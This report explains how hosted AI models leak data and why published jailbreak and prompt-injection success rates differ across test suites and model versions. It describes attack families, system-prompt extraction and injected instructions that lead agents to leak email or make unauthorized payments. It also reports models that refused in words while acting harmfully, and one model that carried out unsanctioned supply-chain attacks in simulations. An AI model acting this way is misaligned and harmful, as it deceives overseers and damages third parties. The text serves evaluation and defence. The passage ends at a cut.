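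The fault was in ordinary software, so training the model to resist injections better would not have closed this route for leaking data. Closing it also did not make the model harder to fool. Lockdown Mode's principle of blocking such routes is still sound because it limits the damage, but it works only if OpenAI has found them all. Check Point Research had already reported another in March. Its *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a hidden path to the internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. In late October, Parameter Labs disclosed a different flaw in the preview feature, which could let an attacker take over an account after the victim opened a shared conversation and clicked once.

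Check Point sells security products and benefits from attention to its findings. But the findings don't depend on a disputed scoring method, and OpenAI's fix is good evidence that the Lockdown Mode fault was real.

### Hidden system instructions

Users can sometimes extract information a model has been instructed to keep secret, without any third party's instructions. In February 2023, a student named Kevin Liu got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its system prompt, including its internal code name, Sydney. A system prompt is hard to protect because it must be in the model's input for the model to follow it, and any instruction not to reveal it is just more text in that input.

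In January 2026, Singapore ran a red teaming challenge to test how easily such secrets leak. More than 80 specialists from 14 Asia-Pacific institutes attacked seven simulated applications, each containing a hidden code. They used English and one regional language per country. The *Challenge Report* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives success rates as the share of attempts that succeeded. The participants mostly acted as users trying to trick the application directly, so the results are only indirect evidence about hijacked assistants.

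| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent behind language differences | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Unusual spellings and encodings | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Social or cultural pressure | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Disguising the request as another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

IMDA concludes that applications in regional languages were generally more vulnerable. The large gap for unusual spellings supports this, but the last row shows almost no difference, and social pressure worked better in English. Participants also faced the same seven challenges in both languages, so solving one version may have helped them with the other. In one case, a single attempt in Khmer, the language of Cambodia, extracted a code that took 58 attempts in English, but the difference in one pair of results could be largely due to luck.

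The applications ran on Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 and a version of it adapted for Southeast Asia. They had weak protection by design, and every participant extracted at least one code in each language. The percentages therefore can't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude. The challenge shows why an application developer should never put a password in a system prompt. In another simulation, a vending machine sold drinks below their price after users made false claims about the cost. Ordinary software could have prevented this by looking up the price.

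### Memorised training text

A model can also leak text from its training data, because it may memorise passages that appear there many times. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, some of which contained people's contact details.

Whole books can leak in the same way. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four hosted models and measured how much of each book came out nearly word for word. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a jailbreak. Without a jailbreak, they recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. GPT-4.1 resisted much longer and refused to continue after 4.0%.

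This leak is more a copyright problem than a security one, because anyone can buy a Harry Potter novel. It becomes a security problem when the memorised text is private. A famous book probably appears in the training data many times, which makes it much easier to recover than a letter that appears once, so the percentages are a poor guide to the risk for private documents. Memorised text is also hard to remove, because it is spread through the model's weights and the provider can't delete it like a file. Providers can filter known passages from the output, retire the model, or train a new one on cleaner data. The researchers gave the providers 90 days' notice before publishing, and their method still worked on some of the systems when that period ended.

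### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who never interacts with a hosted model may still learn what a user's conversation with it is about, because encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the data packets. A chatbot usually sends its reply piece by piece as the model writes it, so the packets form a pattern that depends partly on the content. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could record that pattern.

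In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers trained software to distinguish conversations about money laundering from ordinary ones using only their encrypted traffic. They tested 28 models from several providers and got nearly perfect scores for many of them. A spy would be looking for a few conversations among a great many, so even a small rate of false alarms would produce far more false alarms than real finds. The researchers therefore simulated one target conversation in 10,000. For many models, every conversation the software flagged was about money laundering, though it missed most of the targets. A government could still use this method to identify some of the people who discuss a banned subject.

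The attack reveals whether a conversation is about a topic the spy chose in advance, but it does not recover the text. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced countermeasures by the time of publication. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to the streamed data, which disguises the size of each piece.

### One user's data in another's account

Hosted models serve millions of people from shared machines, so a fault in the surrounding software can expose one user's data to another. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug in an open-source library let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The bug also exposed some paying subscribers' payment details. OpenAI said this might have affected 1.2% of those active during a nine-hour period. The model did not cause the leak, which OpenAI fixed by patching the library.

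A case from September 2026 combined a fault of this kind with a planted instruction. ChatGPT runs code for each account in a separate container, an isolated environment that should have no contact with anyone else's. Check Point Research found that containers from different accounts could pass data to each other through an internal service that they all used to install software. The attack worked only if the victim had connected a Gmail account and the attacker could get an instruction into the victim's session, for example through a shared conversation. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* makes the exposure sound wider than that. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's ordinary question while passing email data to the attacker's account. OpenAI has since shut down the internal service.

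## Why test suites disagree about the same model

Published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 range from 0.5% of attempts to 63% when an attacker gets 100 tries. These figures may all be correct because they come from different test suites. A test suite is a fixed collection of requests, attacks and scoring rules. Its makers decide what to ask for, how to disguise it, how many turns to allow, which languages to use and whether the model has tools. Any of these choices can change a result by more than the difference between two models.

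### Requests, attacks and scoring

A test suite's prompts determine which weaknesses it can find. *SSP-Bench* (2026) divides its safety prompts into nine categories. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 3.05% of the prompts overall, but to 0.66% in one category and 15.28% in its worst. Grok 3 had a much higher overall rate, 28.00%, but the same 15.28% rate in GPT-5's worst category. A suite containing only that category would have rated the two models equally safe. The percentages in that category are consistent with a set of only 72 prompts, so the exact tie is probably luck.

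*When Choices Become Risks* (2026), which studies harmful requests posed as multiple-choice questions, shows a similar effect for a dated snapshot, claude-sonnet-4-20250514. The attack success rate ranged from 7.7% to 57.0% on one set of requests and from 19.0% to 95.7% on another, depending on the test condition.

Isolating the effect of an attack method requires keeping the requests the same. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco used one list of 7,826 harmful requests against Claude Opus 4.8. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts, one-shot persuasion in 3.00%, and an automated search that learns from the model's replies in 8.52%. Part of the gap between the disguises and the search comes from how successes are counted. Franco tried six disguises on every request, so the 80 successes in 46,956 attempts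 could cover at most 80 different requests, or 1.0% of the list, which is still far below 8.52%.

The overall attack success rate also depends on the mix of attacks. Adding thousands of old, easily produced attacks to a suite can make almost any model look safe. If every attempt in Franco's four families of attack counts equally, the rate for Opus 4.8 is 2.0%, because disguises make up 70% of the attempts. If each family counts equally, the rate is 4.8%. Reporting only the strongest family gives 8.5%.

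Scoring rules can matter just as much, even when the judge makes no mistakes. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) used a language model to grade answers from seven small open-weight models. For Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded on 18.4% of prompts if a partly harmful answer counted, but on 0.4% if the answer had to be usable. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which uses a stricter rule, reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, although Franco obtained 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from the same model.

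### One turn or many

Attackers with several turns, each consisting of a user message and a reply, can start with something harmless, see what the model refuses and adjust the next message. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study of eight open-weight models, found that single-prompt attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time on average and multi-turn attacks 64.2%. The success rate was higher over several turns for every model. It rose from 15.3% to 25.9% for Google's small Gemma 3 model and from 22.0% to 92.8% for Mistral Large 2. The paper describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, although its own table gives a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times.

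In May 2026, Cisco followed up with *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study of 15 hosted models. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks on average. They report the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Hosted model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
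| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, but a buyer who saw only the single-turn results would probably have ruled it out. Amazon's two other models also did much better in multi-turn tests than in single-turn ones.

This reversal is odd because more turns should never hurt a good attacker, who could always begin with the prompt that works on its own. The most likely explanation is that the two halves of the study differ in more than the number of turns. Cisco chose its single prompts partly for their high success rates, and the topics seem to differ too. Conley and Chang break down the single-turn results by categories such as profanity and hate speech, and the multi-turn results by categories such as murder and prompt extraction.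 The table therefore compares two different test suites, and the extra turns account for only part of each gap.

*Automating Deception* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation history because it tested hosted models with and without the earlier turns. Including those turns raised the average attack success rate by 12.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.0 point for Claude 3 Haiku, but lowered it by 0.55 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

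A large average increase can also come from a single technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorized payments. At three of its levels, extra turns raised the success rate of attacks that relied on forged receipts from 1 in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183. For false claims of authority, the rate rose only from 5 in 18,885 to 13 in 17,666.

### Languages, tools and settings

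In *Lumen-bench* (2026), Bonás, Laitz and colleagues gave 30 models a set of ordinary office tools and 108 clearly unethical requests, such as removing all women from a list of job applicants. They made each request in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. Even with a system prompt that told it to refuse unethical requests, Llama 3.1 8B carried out 40.22% of the Hindi requests, compared with 1.23% of the English ones.

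That is an extreme case. Under the same system prompt, 14 of the 30 models did more harm in Hindi than in English, four did less and 12 tied, mostly at zero. Awkward translations may account for some of the differences, because a language model translated the requests from Portuguese without a systematic human check. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no substantive tool calls in any language, but hosted models have been less safe in some other languages than in English. Bonás and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Deng and colleagues in which ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.63% in English to 28.25% in Bengali.

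Giving a model tools lets a suite detect harmful actions that the model's text can hide. In 8.57% of cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it refused or objected in words but carried out the harmful action anyway. Anyone scoring only the text would have counted these cases as refusals. When the researchers replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of them changed something, such as a file or an applicant's status. The 8.57% is uncertain because a comparison with one author's labels suggests that the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 24%.

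Bonás and colleagues checked whether models completed few harmful requests only because they were weak, by pairing 11 of the requests with legitimate tasks that needed the same tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 legitimate trials and none of the harmful ones, so a lack of ability does not explain its result. By contrast, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* found that hidden instructions hijacked OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in 30.9% of attacks and GPT-5.4 in 58.1%, and attributes the difference to the smaller model overlooking the instructions.

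The type of tool an assistant uses can change how models compare. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on assistants with text-based tools (4.82% of attempts) than on those operating a graphical interface (3.13%). But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded less often when it used text-based tools (8.9%) than when it operated a graphical interface (16.2%).

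Some of the most important settings may not appear in a suite's description. When Bonás and colleagues replaced the system prompt about ethics with a neutral one, harmful actions rose from 2.76% to 13.64% of trials. Turning reasoning off roughly doubled the multi-turn rate for Grok 4.1 Fast. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handles harmful requests better in its own app, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. A suite that tests the API this way may therefore overstate the risk for app users.

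### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A test with fixed attacks gives every model the same texts and is easy to repeat, but it only shows whether a model withstands attacks that people have already thought of. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

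Adaptive attacks are clearly the better test of a defence, but they are harder to use for comparing models because the result also depends on the attacker. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a language model played the attacker and sometimes refused to write the attack. It refused on three turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gemini look more resistant than it was. The study was also tiny, and its 40% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 represents two conversations out of five. Franco changed the attacking model between rounds of testing and warns that the later results compare pairs of attacker and target, rather than targets alone. Reports of adaptive results need to name the attacker and its budget as well as the model under test.

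### One model, three suites

Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from three test suites that measure quite different things. The results list the model's version name rather than a dated snapshot, so changes in the software around the model could explain some of the differences in the results.

| Suite | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, single-turn (Conley and Chang) | One reply gives the attacker what the prompt was after | 2.19% of prompts |
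| Cisco, multi-turn (Conley and Chang) | The same, in an attack over several turns | 11.16% of attacks |
| Gray Swan competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | A planted instruction causes a harmful action, which the reply usually also has to conceal | 0.5% of attempts |
| Selected attacks from the competition, rerun (Dziemian and colleagues) | The same | 2.5% of attacks |
| Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | A "very strong" prompt injection gets past the model's safeguards | 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, 63% with 100 |

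The competition has the lowest success rate because it counts every contestant's failed attempts. The rerun used only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, and the rate rose fivefold although the model and the definition of success were the same. Just 44 attacks, those that had originally beaten Opus 4.5, produced at least 22 of its roughly 67 failures in the rerun.

The Gray Swan benchmark also starts with strong attacks, and most of the climb to 63% comes from allowing more attempts.

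Cisco tested attacks by users and Gray Swan tested indirect prompt injections, so the similarity between Cisco's 2.19% and the rerun's 2.5% is a coincidence. Cisco's multi-turn rate is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If Opus 4.5 had a typical share of the conversations, an 11% rate per attack could mean that the attacker succeeded at least once in 11% to about 54% of its conversations.

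### How public suites age

Once a suite is public, providers can legitimately use it to train their models, because a list of working attacks is useful training material. But a model that has learned to refuse the published attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones, so its score is no longer a good estimate of its general resistance. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list this kind of contamination among the risks to evaluation data.

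The Gray Swan competition's organisers gave participating providers the attacks on their own models so that the providers could improve those models. As the previous section described, some newer models resist the old attacks but still fall to new ones. Part of the apparent progress may therefore be specific to attacks that providers already knew, and this is hard to tell apart from a general improvement in security.

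Test suites may also disagree because the model's training data included one suite's requests or papers about them. The model might then refuse a familiar request but answer a new one with the same aim. Testers can check for this by rewriting some of the requests. If attacks succeed much more often with the rewritten versions, the original score partly reflected the model's familiarity with the suite.

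A third problem is that many test items labelled harmful don't violate any provider's policy. Cisco names profanity and specialised advice among the areas where single-turn attacks succeeded most often. A chatbot that swears when a user asks it to, or explains a point of tax law, may be doing what its provider intended.

Requests that a suite expects the model to refuse but the provider allows distort the results more as models improve. Suppose a suite has 1,000 requests, including 20 of this kind. If the model answers those 20 and 180 that it should refuse, a tenth of its recorded failures are false. After better training, it may still answer those 20 but only ten that it should refuse, so 20 of its 30 recorded failures are false. The suite then mostly measures how far its makers disagree with the provider's policy. Checking each request against the provider's published rules would fix this,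 but those rules differ between providers and change over time.

### Private suites

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend the obvious remedy, which is to keep test suites private and out of training data. Secrecy also keeps effective attacks away from people who would use them. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software but withheld most of the attack texts. The 95 they released had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL but on none of the hosted models.

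Outsiders can't check whether a private suite's requests are really harmful, whether its attacks favour one provider or whether its judge was right. This matters most when the tester has something to sell, as Cisco does. Conley and Chang disclose that they took the success labels from the company's existing data without judging the responses again, but readers still have to trust those labels.

A test suite is also hard to keep secret when the model is hosted, because the tester has to send every prompt to the provider's servers. After a single run, the provider may be able to keep and study the prompts, even if no one else has seen them.

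A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring rules and a sample of the items, and let an independent body examine the rest. The Gray Swan organisers do something similar. They shared the full data with the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, and offer to run the private attacks for others.

### Comparisons that hold up

Comparisons are safest between models tested on the same suite, with the same settings, at about the same time. Even then, the ranking applies only to what the suite tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to attack in the Gray Swan competition, but Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both did worse than Gemini when the organisers reran the selected attacks.

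Scores that providers publish for their own models are rarely comparable. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about prompt injection. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 on four kinds of tool use, with repeated attempts for some. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connected services, and Google had published no prompt injection test for Gemini 3. A reader can't rank these three models from the companies' documents.

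A ranking is more convincing when it recurs in suites that use different requests and attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than Gemini 3 Pro in three suites, although the success rates varied widely between them. In Cisco's multi-turn tests, 11.16% of attacks succeeded against Claude and 73.35% against Gemini. In the rerun of the competition's attacks, the rates were 2.5% and 16%. The Decoder reports the same order in the Gray Swan benchmark. Two of the three suites come from Gray Swan, so they are not fully independent.

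The other sound comparison is to run the same suite on the same model over time, which can reveal changes to the model's safeguards. The suite has to stay the same for this to work, but testers also need to keep replacing old attacks. Cisco, for example, says it will keep refining the method behind its public leaderboard, so a model's score there could change even if the model does not. Testers can deal with this by running the old and new versions of a suite side by side for a while. If the attacks in an old suite succeed less often, the safeguards may have improved generally, or the provider may have trained on that suite. A rise in the attack success rate is more informative, because suites become easier to pass as they age.

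## How results change with the model version

Testers can tell from a repeated test whether a model's safeguards have changed only if they know what else has changed. A provider can replace the model, adjust a filter or alter how long the model reasons before answering, all without changing the product name. Outsiders can notice some of these changes much more easily than others.

### Four changes behind one name

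| Change | What it alters | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| New generation, such as GPT-5.5 after GPT-5.4 | The model, and often its safeguards | The announcement and a new version number |
| New snapshot behind an alias | The weights | A changelog entry, if the provider publishes one; otherwise only different answers |
| New filter or system prompt | What reaches the model or the user | More or fewer blocks through the API; a new hidden system prompt leaves no label |
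| Different reasoning or tool setting | How the same model works on a request | Everything, if the tester chooses the setting; little in a chat app |

Testers can often detect a new filter by recording whether each refusal came from the model or from an API block. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) did this with 398 hazardous biology questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public, collecting ten responses to each question without using a jailbreak. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the time and wrote every refusal itself. On 2 July it refused 73.5% of the time, and almost all the refusals were API blocks. Google had most likely added or tightened a filter.

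LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Grok 4.6 several times and found that the latest version under that name was much better at refusing disguised dangerous tasks while still helping with routine research. According to LatchBio, nearly all the refusals came from the model itself, not from a separate filter. This suggests that the improvement came from new weights or a new hidden system prompt, but an outsider can't tell which.

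A filter can also hide a change in the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions that shared one checkpoint, or saved set of weights, but had different safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, had found that earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening even with the separate filters off. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. Every version with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so a customer testing the finished product would not have noticed the change. The model's own refusals matter because they are the next barrier once an attacker gets past the filter.

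Settings are easier to track, since API users can usually choose them. A setting sometimes has its own product name. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that does extra computation in parallel while it answers. OpenAI (2026) generally treats the safety results for one as good evidence about the other in its GPT-5.5 system card, but tests Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risk.

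### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the longest public series of safeguard tests, evaluating leading models since November 2023. In May 2024 it reported that every model it had tested was highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts searched each system for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. They found one for the first system in ten minutes, using an attack that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new attack. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

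AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. With these jailbreaks, its experts obtained forbidden information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. The improvement is therefore in how long an attack takes, not in what the attacker obtains.

The 40-fold figure compares only two systems. AISI doesn't name them, and they may come from different providers, so the figure doesn't show that any one provider's safeguards improved that much. Search times also depend on skill and luck. A team that tried the right idea first might have broken the second system in two hours. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, especially since the attack that broke the first system was publicly available.

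In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Xander Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and attributes the improvement to providers' investment rather than to more capable models. Davies's team at AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. This is good evidence against capability as the main cause, because the model was equally capable in both tests. Providers had added classifiers and training for biology. The subject may also matter, since AISI notes that a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to block without obstructing honest users.

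Protection also varies between providers. Davies's team needed about 30 minutes for some of the latest models and about five hours for others. Protection may also vary between models from the same provider. Marshall and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the hazardous biology questions, while larger Claude models of the same generation refused just over 90%. Most of the 52 models they tested answered every question on one hazardous biology theme, which the researchers leave unnamed for safety. Davies points out that a model can look very secure in its system card and still produce toxic text that someone posts online the same day. The system card and the post may both be accurate, because they concern different requests.

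AISI tested the link between capability and resistance directly by comparing models' scores on the GPQA science questions with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The corresponding correlation, about 0.31, is as weak as the one Dziemian and colleagues found for indirect prompt injections. Both results come from competitions run with Gray Swan, so they are not fully independent. The weak correlation shows that capability alone doesn't protect a model. Because the comparison didn't measure investment, it can't show that investment does.

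AISI's 2026 jailbreak results for OpenAI's models concern cybersecurity, so they don't directly continue the biology series. The Decoder reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks where the model acts over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Six hours is far longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for harmful requests outside biology, which suggests that OpenAI had extended strong protection to a second subject. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how effective the final version was.

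Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by a security vendor, cites OpenAI's system card as reporting that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model. AISI found them in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it blocked those specific attacks before release. FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI's mostly automated attacks targeted the released product, while AISI's experts worked on earlier versions.

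Davies thinks providers are a long way from solving the problem, and expects attacks to keep growing more sophisticated as defences improve. If they do, the hours AISI reports understate how much safeguards have improved, because its experts have also become better at attacking them.

### The same test, week after week

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave an early demonstration that a hosted model's behavior can change within months. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%. With a role-play jailbreak, GPT-4's share fell from 78% to 31%, but GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%.

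A comparison of two dates can't separate a trend from ordinary variation. Naik (2026), in *Responsible AI Model Evaluations*, tried to separate them with nine runs of an automated test. Naik calls it a nine-week study, though the runs took place over six weeks, from 10 April to 22 May 2026. Each run drew 500 prompts per model from a public collection, 400 of them attacks and 100 harmless. The study covered seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, four of them in every run. A pattern-matching program and Claude Haiku judged the responses.

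The table gives the share of attack prompts that succeeded in four consecutive runs.

| Model | 12 April | 14 April | 17 April | 24 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.50% | 4.25% | 4.00% | 6.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.00% | 2.75% | 3.25% | 6.50% |
| GPT-4o | 6.50% | 3.25% | 3.75% | 7.00% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.00% | 5.50% | 6.00% | 9.50% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's results improved on 13 April and worsened a week later, and the results for OpenAI's models changed in the same way at the same times. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have both strengthened their safeguards and then weakened them on the same dates, so the new selection of prompts in each run is a better explanation. Naik also attributes the swings to sampling.

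A simple calculation shows how large such swings can be. If the true rates on two runs are equal, chance will produce a gap larger than the following margin less than about 5% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the measured rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of different prompts. Repeated responses to one prompt shouldn't count towards *n*, because they tend to be similar. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates of 7.00% and 2.75%, with 400 prompts each, the margin is about 3 percentage points, which is smaller than the gap of 4.25 points. However, nine runs allow 36 comparisons per model, so a few gaps are likely to exceed the margin even if nothing has changed.

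Testers can avoid much of this noise by using the same prompts every time. Marshall and colleagues did so when they re-ran BioTIER on four models in July 2026. SecureBio, where they work, now repeats the test regularly. The last row of the table below comes from its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

| Model | Hazardous questions refused, first run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
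| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% (May) | 73.5% (2 July) |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% (May) | 52.3% (2 July) |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% (May) | 68.0% (2 July) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% (May) | 95.0% (2 July) |
| Grok 4.7 | 88.5% (early October) | About 80% (early November) |

With 398 questions, the margin of error on a change is at most about 7 points, and using the same questions each time usually makes it smaller. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain any of these changes except the tiny one for Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the four models that Marshall and colleagues re-ran had become less likely to refuse within weeks, even though their names had not changed.

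BioTIER also includes 144 harmless or borderline questions that a model should answer. In the July re-runs, the share answered moved by no more than about 2 points. Later, Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of these questions on 29 October 2026 to 56.7% on 5 November, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. The margin of error is about 11 points, so the 19-point rise is almost certainly real. SecureBio traced both this rise and Grok 4.7's decline to changes in how often the API blocked requests. Most other models on its dashboard stayed steady that autumn.

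BioTIER's questions contain no attack, so these results don't show whether jailbreaks became easier. A narrower filter may let more honest biologists through without helping anyone else, or it may leave gaps that disguised requests can get through. Finding out which would require running the same attacks before and after the change. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests new releases with private sets of jailbreaks. In its November 2026 tests, a single attempt had an estimated 2.9% chance of getting help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance from Gemini 4 Neon. These figures allow comparisons between releases, but only repeated tests of the same release can detect a filter change made after it came out.

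### Newer versions that did worse

Newer generations usually refuse more. Gemini 2.5 models refused roughly 9% to 12% of BioTIER's hazardous questions, compared with 45% to 54% for the Gemini 3 generation before the July re-run. However, a particular update may not be an improvement.

GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of the questions in May, while its predecessor GPT-5.4 had refused 73.3%. The gap of 6.1 points is just inside the 6.3-point margin of error, so it may be chance. By July, GPT-5.5's refusal rate was 21 points below GPT-5.4's earlier result, far beyond sampling error. Most of that difference arose after GPT-5.5's release, so it looks more like a change to the safeguards than a difference between generations. Marshall and colleagues didn't re-run GPT-5.4 in July, and OpenAI may have loosened its safeguards on both models.

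In Naik's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 resisted attacks better overall than the older Opus 4.6, but it may have regressed in multi-turn attacks. In the five runs that included both models, 4.0% of attack prompts succeeded against Opus 4.7 and 6.1% against Opus 4.6, a difference larger than the margin of about 1.4 points. When Naik continued a small sample of attacks for ten turns, the failure rate rose by an average of 0.78 percentage points per turn for Opus 4.7 and fell by 0.12 for Opus 4.6.

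Each run tested each model in 20 conversations, a 5% sample of 400 prompts. One extra failed conversation raises the failure rate by 5 points, or about 0.56 points per turn over the nine steps between ten turns. All of Naik's averages fit whole numbers of conversations counted this way. Opus 4.7's average corresponds to about seven more failures at the end than at the start in 100 conversations, and Opus 4.6's to two fewer in 180. Luck alone would rarely produce that difference, but Opus 4.6 was also tested in four earlier runs with other prompts, which may have been easier. The comparison is worth repeating with identical prompts. The highest reading in the study, GPT-4o Mini's +1.67 on 22 May, corresponds to only three more failed conversations at the end than at the start.

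A later model can also behave worse even when no attacker is involved. In September 2026, AISI asked OpenAI's models to complete simulated cybersecurity evaluations and watched for attacks on targets outside the task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. AISI had switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt on its own. The result therefore shows a worse tendency in the model, but not whether outsiders could jailbreak the finished product more easily.

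Release dates are also a poor guide to security across companies. When F5 (2026), which sells security products, updated its monthly leaderboard in August, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom, below many older models. Ranks don't show a margin of error, but FAR.AI had also found Grok 4.5 the cheapest to jailbreak of the four models it tested.

### What a report must record

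Someone who wants to repeat a test needs enough detail to run it under the same conditions, or at least to know which conditions have changed. A report should give:

- the exact model name the tester called, including the snapshot if there is one, and the dates of the first and last requests
- the route (app or API), the type of account, and any filters the tester could switch on or off
- the system prompt, the reasoning and tool settings, and the number of turns
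- the version of the test suite, and whether every model and every run received the same prompts
- the number of attempts per goal, the judge, and the rules for doubtful cases
- how each refusal arrived: in the model's own words, as a block by the API, or as an empty reply
- for adaptive attacks, the attacker's skill, time and budget

*BioTIER* is a good example for most of these items. Marshall and colleagues list a run date for each model, used the highest publicly available reasoning setting where there was one, and allowed one turn without tools. They counted an API block as a refusal, and a majority of three judge models decided the other cases. They also counted a reply as a refusal if it was empty and they could recover no reasoning from the model. Readers need to know this last rule because a technical fault that returns nothing would make a model look safer.

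Two testers who use the same prompts on the same model can get different results if they access it in different ways. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. For this index, Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their providers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without separate safety classifiers. Someone who tested the same open-weight model through a company that adds a filter could get a much better score. Artificial Analysis also keeps its launch results in a dated article, apart from the live leaderboard, so a reader who follows an old citation finds the original numbers.

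Some conditions will stay unknown to testers, such as a hidden system prompt or a filter's threshold. Testers can partly compensate by saving the full responses and running a second model alongside as a control. GPT-4o was an unplanned control in Naik's data. Its results also swung, so the swings in Claude Sonnet 4.6's results probably came from the prompts.

### How long a finding stays valid

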